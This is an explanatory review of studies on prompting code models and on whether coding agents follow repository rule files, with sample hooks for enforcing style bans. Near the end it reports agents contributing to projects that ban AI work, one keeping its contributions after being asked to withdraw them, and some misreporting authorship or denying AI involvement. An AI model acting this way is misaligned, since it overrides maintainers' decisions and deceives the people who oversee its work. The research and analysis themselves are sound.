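Directives more than halved the length of the programs and removed most of the docstrings. Examples alone shortened the programs by a fifth and removed almost none of the docstrings. Nearly all the programs passed a simple test of whether they worked. The remaining docstrings aren't necessarily violations, because the directive allowed them where a function's purpose was unclear.

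Bohr concludes that directives, unlike examples, also restrained growth during revision. Programs written under directives did gain fewer tokens, but they were much shorter to begin with and grew more than the others in proportion to their length, as the percentages in brackets show. They were still far shorter after the revision, so the directives had a lasting effect, but there is no sign that they reduced the rate of growth.

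The results suggest that a directive works better than an example for getting a model to leave something out. A sample function without a docstring shows that such code is acceptable, but not that the omission was deliberate. But adding examples to the directives shortened the programs by another third, so it can be worth using both.

An example works better than instructions alone when the output needs a particular layout. Wu and colleagues first used only instructions to ask models for Java programs in a fixed format. The models didn't follow the format consistently, so the researchers added one worked example to the prompt. This helped, but they don't report by how much. The 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model that sometimes missed its requested format also scored much higher when the prompt included examples. Both experiments used old models, and current ones probably need an example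 less often for a simple format.

### When examples do damage

Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, found that badly matched examples can make code much worse. They gave four models 230 Java and 230 Python problems, either with no examples or with the same three examples for every problem. They also varied the system prompt, from a bare request for working code to a version with four added rules. The table shows pass@1 percentages for Java under greedy decoding.

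| Model | No examples, short prompt | Three examples, short prompt | Three examples, longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 32.6 | 29.6 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.6 | 13.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.4 | 7.0 | 27.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.6 | 14.3 | 29.6 |

Adding three fixed examples to the short prompt reduced the largest Qwen model's successes in Java by four fifths. In Python, the same change moved every model's score by less than 1.5 points. Choosing examples that resembled each problem helped the 32-billion-parameter model and gpt-oss-20b, but both still did worse than with no examples.

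One possible reason is that the larger models copied the form of the examples even when the problem called for something else. Adding one rule, to keep strictly to the requested function signature and output type, raised the largest Qwen model's score from 7.0% to 17.0%. We would expect this gain if many of the failures were errors of form, but Cheng and Mastropaolo's scores count only passed tests, so this explanation remains a guess.

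If a sample solution contains an import or an unusual structure, the model may copy that along with the style the user wanted.

### When more detail hurts

Extra rules can make a small model solve fewer problems. Without examples, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 32.6% of Cheng and Mastropaolo's Java problems with the short prompt and 35.7% when they added the rule about signatures. Its score fell to 27.4% when they also asked for exception handling, and stayed near 27% as they added more rules. The larger models showed no such loss in Java, and most changes in their scores were too small to distinguish from chance.

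Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, removed detail instead of adding it. They deleted one requirement from each task description, or replaced precise words with vaguer ones, and gave the results to ten models. On HumanEval, which has short descriptions, deleting a requirement lowered pass@1 by 11.8 points on average, and vaguer words lowered it by 7.1. On LiveCodeBench, which has long descriptions with sample inputs and outputs, the losses were 0.9 and 0.2 points. If one part of a long description is missing, the model can often recover the information from another part.

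Some LiveCodeBench programs even improved. In one problem, a traveller has to visit every city in a network of roads with no loops. The shortest route is twice the total length of the roads, minus the longest path between two cities. In the sample, the roads add up to 9 and the longest path is 7, so the answer is 18 − 7 = 11. One model subtracted the longest single road, 4, and got 14. When the researchers deleted the line limiting each road's length to a billion, the model wrote the correct program. They suggest that this limit, together with a warning about large numbers, had led the model to the wrong method.

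This explanation is plausible, but under greedy decoding almost any change to a prompt will fix some programs and break others, so explanations like it are easy to find. On LiveCodeBench, vaguer wording fixed 41 programs per model and broke 43.

Akli and colleagues reply that 69 problems improved in at least two models, and infer that something in the original descriptions was misleading. But vaguer wording fixed 411 programs across the ten models. If those fixes were spread at random over the 1,055 problems, almost 60 problems would have improved in at least two models. For deleted requirements, the number expected by chance is about 30, and the study found 27. So there is little evidence that precise descriptions often mislead models. The losses on HumanEval are a much better guide to what happens when a short prompt omits a requirement.

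Details about what the code must do are usually worth including. In *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026) started with prompts that had failed ten times in a row. They had each model correct its code using the test errors, then rewrite the prompt to produce working code. Of the 627 successful rewrites they examined, 57% added details of the method, 44% clarified the input or output format, 24% added examples, 19% stated which libraries to use and what for, and 9% used firmer language, such as "must" in place of "should".

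These percentages show how often each change appeared in a prompt that worked, not how much it contributed. Most rewrites made several changes at once, so the study gives no separate evidence that "must" helps. The study also measured whether code passed tests rather than whether it followed style rules.

### A prompt for a function without imports or comments

The `incr_list` request at the start ended with "Return only the function. No imports, no comments." The version below is based on the available evidence, which is limited.

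```text
Write this Python function:

def incr_list(l: list[int]) -> list[int]

It returns a new list with every number increased by one.
For example, incr_list([1, 2, 3]) returns [2, 3, 4].

Use only Python's built-in functions and types.
Do not write any import statements.
Do not write any comments or docstrings.
Output only this function, with no tests, other functions or explanation.
```

- *The signature uses `list[int]`.* This removes the reason for the line `from typing import List` in the unwanted answer. The support is indirect and comes from the failed ban on `urllib`.
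- *The prompt includes a sample call.* Midolo and colleagues' rewrites suggest that such examples help models write correct code. There is no evidence that they improve compliance with the other rules. The sample shows only what the function does, so it contains no coding style for the model to copy.
- *The import rule names both what to use and what to avoid.* No experiment has compared this with either half alone. Rana's work on forbidden words gives no strong reason to avoid naming imports.
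- *The comment rule mentions docstrings.* Without this, "no comments" is ambiguous. The strictest policy in Pan and colleagues' experiment named both, and most models largely obeyed it, but nobody has tested whether a plain "no comments" would have worked as well.
- *The rules are direct commands that cover the whole answer.* Direct wording did well for both Claude models in the four-style experiment. That rule demanded a comment, so applying the result to bans is an extrapolation.
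- *The last line lists the unwanted extras.* It names the kinds of material that CodeLlama added after its functions. Evidence that listing them works better than "return only the function" is lacking.

The prompt gives no reasons for its rules, because a reason helped one model and hurt another. It also has no sample solution. If a system prompt will serve many similar tasks, Bohr's results justify adding one or two short functions in the desired style, provided that someone checks that the programs still pass their tests. On harder problems, banning comments can make some models less accurate, so it is safer to leave out that rule and remove the comments afterwards.

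## Whether agents follow written rules in real repositories

The wording experiments used real projects, but the researchers supplied the rule. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents treat the rules that developers write for their own projects. It covers 621 versions of agent context files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) from 268 public repositories. Copilot, Claude Code or Codex made each commit while one of those versions was in force. On average, the agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but very few rules had a rate near that average.

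### From a written rule to a checking script

A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. Voria and colleagues kept the 6,552 that the model classed as clearly stated, concrete and checkable from the changed files. "Run the linter" is not checkable in this way, because the changed files don't show whether the agent ran it.

Each remaining rule then needed its own script to check whether a commit followed it. A rule might require method names in camelCase, such as `readFile`. For each rule, a second model wrote ten candidate scripts and, separately, ten pairs of invented commits, one following the rule and one breaking it. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and its results largely matched those of another script. This gave them scripts for 4,123 rules.

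A Python naming rule doesn't apply to a commit that changes only a configuration file, so a commit counted for a rule only if it touched the same type of file as the rule's invented commits. Half of the rules had no matching commits, which left 2,053 rules and 18,594 rule-commit pairs.

### Always or never

The agents followed 54.4% of these rules in every applicable commit and 37.3% in none. Only 8.3% of the rules fell in between.

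Small samples exaggerate the split between rules at 0% and rules at 100%. The median rule had three applicable commits, and about a quarter of the rules had just one, which can only give 0% or 100%. But small samples can't explain most of the split. If agents followed every rule 60% of the time, independently in each commit, only about 9% of rules with five commits (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) would come out at 0% or 100%. Of the 819 rules with five or more commits, 86.2% did. Evidently, commits repeatedly fail the checks for some rules and repeatedly pass them for others.

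The fault may lie in the checking scripts, though. Voria and colleagues read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) faithfully implemented their rule. The most common error was to treat an example as a requirement, such as a file name that the developers had mentioned only as an illustration. A script like that can fail commit after commit, however well the agent behaves. Many scripts were also too lenient, because 62.3% reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant. Any irrelevant commit that got past the file-type filter would therefore probably count as a success. A faulty script tends to make the same mistake every time, which pushes its rule's compliance rate towards 0% or 100%. Voria and colleagues compare compliance to a switch rather than a dial, but faulty scripts probably cause some of that all-or-nothing pattern.

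The scripts could also be very strict. The camelCase check covers every method name the commit adds or changes, so one bad name fails the whole commit. The scripts also read each changed file in full, so someone else's old violation could count against the agent every time it edited that file. The 37.3% may therefore include rules that the agents mostly followed.

A score of 100% doesn't show that the rule worked, because the study has no comparison without the rule and some rules ask for what an agent would have done anyway. There seems to be good evidence that compliance differs greatly from rule to rule. The exact shares are much less certain, since some errors overstate compliance and others understate it.

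Agents followed rules about implementation details more often than rules about testing (63.6% against 49.2%). This was the only difference between categories that remained when the researchers left out rules with few commits. Rules about comments and imports probably belong mostly to the implementation category, but the study has no separate figures for them, and its worked examples of style rules are about naming.

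### Rules the agents never opened

Commits can't show whether an agent ignored a rule or never received it. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) could tell these cases apart because they recorded which files each agent opened. Four agents worked on 106 issues from 49 open-source projects that have rules about contributions made with AI. Some of those rules add a step, such as disclosing the use of AI or running certain checks before submitting. Others require the agent to refuse to contribute at all or to leave a particular step to a human.

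In the unaided condition, the agent received the repository as it stood. In another condition, the researchers copied the exact rule into AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start. When an unaided run broke the rule, they also tested a correction by sending the agent one message that named the clause and asked it to fix the submission. The table gives the percentage of runs that complied, and the correction rows include runs that had complied without help.

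| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | Unaided | 23 | 17 | 40 | 37 |
| | Rule supplied | 20 | 60 | 76 | 77 |
| | One correction | 81 | 55 | 96 | 97 |
| Run the required checks | Unaided | 54 | 4 | 92 | 42 |
| | Rule supplied | 46 | 8 | 92 | 42 |
| | One correction | 97 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Refuse banned work | Unaided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
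| | Rule supplied | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | One correction | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |

No agent left a reserved step to a human without help either, in 37 runs.

In 242 of the 248 unaided violations (97.6%), the agent had never opened the policy. But agents skipped the policy in nearly all runs, including those that complied, so this doesn't prove that reading it would have helped. The runs with the rule supplied are better evidence, and their results differ for each kind of rule.

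Agents failed to disclose their involvement in large part because they hadn't read the rule requiring it. Three of the four disclosed it much more often once they were given the rule. Giving them the rule about checks made almost no difference. GPT-5.5 usually ran the checks with or without the rule, and GPT-5.3-Codex usually didn't. GPT-5.3-Codex did run them every time after a correction, so it was able to comply but had not acted on the text in the file.

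Agents disobeyed most clearly when repositories banned AI contributions. Only GPT-5.5 refused to contribute when supplied with the ban, and it did so in 3 of 30 runs. When told to withdraw its contributions from the 30 runs without the ban supplied, it kept all of them.

The agents had some excuse, because the user had asked for a fix and the project had forbidden one. Yang and colleagues also counted local commits with a draft description as a submission, though a user might want such a patch for private use. The excuse is weaker after a message asking the agent to withdraw.

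These zeros don't predict how often agents will obey "no comments", because the bans here required the agent to give up the job. An agent told not to write comments can still finish its job, and most of the models in Pan and colleagues' experiment could leave something out while doing so.

### Whether context files help with the task

Even when agents obey a context file, it may not help them solve more tasks. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written context files. Each agent attempted every task with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file.

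The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and the generated files lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files increased the cost of a task by 23% on average, and developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

The extra cost came partly from obedience. With a context file, the agents ran more tests and read more files. They used `uv`, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. (Projects that mention `uv` are also likelier to be set up for it, so the file may not deserve all the credit.)

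*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reported a similar result with newer models. Claude Code passed 55.6% of its runs with the project's context file in the prompt and 53.3% without it, while Codex passed 56.9% with it and 58.8% without it. With only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, the study would often have missed even a 30-point effect. Runs that narrowly failed usually did so because of a flaw in the implementation, which no fact about the project would have prevented.

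A warning in a project's file that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes may have led Claude Code to run the suite less often. With that file in the prompt, Claude Code started the full suite 2.4 times per run on average, down from 3.7. This evidence is weak because it comes from only a handful of tasks.

Both studies counted passed tests, which is the wrong measure for a style rule because rules such as a ban on comments aren't meant to make more tests pass. The results are a good reason to leave out overviews of the codebase, which didn't help Gloaguen and colleagues' agents find the relevant files any sooner, but they don't justify omitting a project's unusual conventions.

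### Why the files keep growing

Developers rarely remove anything from these files. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. A file's instruction count more than tripled (+226%) over its lifetime. Excluding wholesale rewrites, the net gain was 4.7 instructions per commit. The median file ended with 39 instructions.

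Commits that removed at least three quarters of a file accounted for 67.2% of deleted instructions. Chakrabarti followed 52 files through their first such rewrite and found that they grew by 2.8% per commit before it and 4.8% per commit afterwards.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added a rule. Adding a rule is easy, but deleting it is safe only if someone knows what it was meant to prevent. That is hard to discover by trial and error. If two rules prevent the same mistake, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless until somebody removes them together. Testing every combination of 39 rules would take 2³⁹ trials, or about 550 billion.

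The deletion records fit this account. Developers became less likely to delete a rule as it got older, whereas they would have become more likely to if they were steadily removing outdated rules. Chakrabarti's model also fitted the data better than one that explains the pattern by developers deleting weak rules early and keeping the good ones.

Longer instruction files can give an agent more rules to break. Length itself may do less harm, since McMillan's agent followed its one marker rule about equally well in files of 25 and 500 lines. Anthropic nevertheless warns that longer files reduce adherence and recommends keeping them under 200 lines.

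A possible remedy is to record the reason next to each rule. Chakrabarti had models maintain prompts over 51 rounds of feedback. The prompts ended up 211% larger than the reference version without such notes and 1.4% larger with them. The output satisfied 44% of the hidden requirements in both cases, so the notes kept the prompts short but did not make them more effective. The model that followed the prompt never saw the notes. Claude Code allows something similar, because it strips HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before loading the file.

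### Checks outside the model

Some rules don't need to be in the prompt, because an ordinary program can enforce them. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) describes a written instruction as the wrong tool for preventing something that must never happen. The model will follow the instruction most of the time, but may fail to in a long session or an ambiguous situation.

Programmers had tools for this long before coding agents. A formatter rewrites the layout of code, including its indentation and quotation marks. A linter reports faults and can fix some of them. Claude Code can run these tools through a *hook*, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as after every edit, whether or not the model would choose to.

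#### Removing an unused import

Suppose an agent writes this file, `stats.py`:

```python
import os
import numpy as np

def mean(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

The function uses neither import. The Python linter Ruff flags unused imports under its rule *unused-import (F401)* and can often delete them. Running `ruff check --select F401 --fix stats.py` leaves only the function.

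If the hook runs after every edit, it may delete an import that the agent was about to use in its next edit. Running it after the agent has finished is safer.

F401 would not have removed `from typing import List` from the unwanted `incr_list` answer, because that function uses `List`. It also would not flag NumPy in a program that calls `np.mean` on three numbers. A prompt that bans all imports needs a stricter check, which can use Python's parser to reject every import statement. If the prompt bans only one library, a team can also run the tests on a machine without it, so the program fails as soon as a test reaches the import.

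#### Rejecting a comment

This script looks for a comment in a Python file:

```python
import sys
import tokenize

with open(sys.argv[1]) as source:
    for token in tokenize.generate_tokens(source.readline):
        if token.type == tokenize.COMMENT:
            print(f"Line {token.start[0]}: remove this comment.", file=sys.stderr)
            sys.exit(2)
```

The comment check splits the file into tokens the way Python does, so it won't mistake the `#` in a string such as `"#ff0000"` for a comment. Docstrings count as strings, so banning them requires a second check.

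The 2 in the last line is an exit code. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, a command that exits with code 2 in Claude Code can send its error message back to the model, which can then correct the file. With most other error codes, the work continues, so if the script crashes on a half-written file, Python exits with code 1 and the comment gets through. An agent can also change files through shell commands, which don't trigger a hook on the editing tools. Anthropic suggests adding a hook that scans all the files when the agent finishes its turn.

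In a real project, the hook would need to check only the lines the agent added, or it would require removing everyone else's comments too. It would also need exceptions for comments that other tools use, such as `# type: ignore`.

Yang and colleagues' corrections got GPT-5.3-Codex to run the required checks every time, which suggests that this kind of feedback can work much better than a line in a context file. For models that rely on their comments, though, it is still safer to strip the comments at the end.

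#### What to leave in the file

Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026) recommends removing rules that a tool already enforces and instead giving the agent the command that runs the tool, such as `dotnet format --verify-no-changes`. It makes an exception for rules that the model needs before it chooses an implementation. A ban on a library is one example, since an agent that learns of the ban only at the end may have to rewrite the whole program.

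Other rules have to stay in words because no simple program can check whether code follows them. "Comment only where the code is unclear" depends on what a reader would find unclear, and "Don't use a heavy library for a simple job" depends on the job. A script can count the comments or list the imports, but it can't determine which ones were worth including.

Claude Code also lets a hook ask a model such questions. This reintroduces the errors of model judges, and a wrong verdict now leads the agent to change good code. Model-written checks need care too. About three in ten of the scripts that Voria and colleagues sampled were unfaithful, even though their method selected rules that a program should be able to check.

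Bans on AI contributions pose a different enforcement problem, because agents sometimes misreport who wrote the code. Yang and colleagues advise projects to block such work outside the agent, for instance with a bot that closes AI-authored submissions. But such a bot needs accurate authorship information, and some runs of GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek credited another company's model, while others ticked a box stating that no AI was involved. Required human review doesn't rely on the agent's disclosure, but it takes up the maintainers' time, which many of these bans are meant to save.
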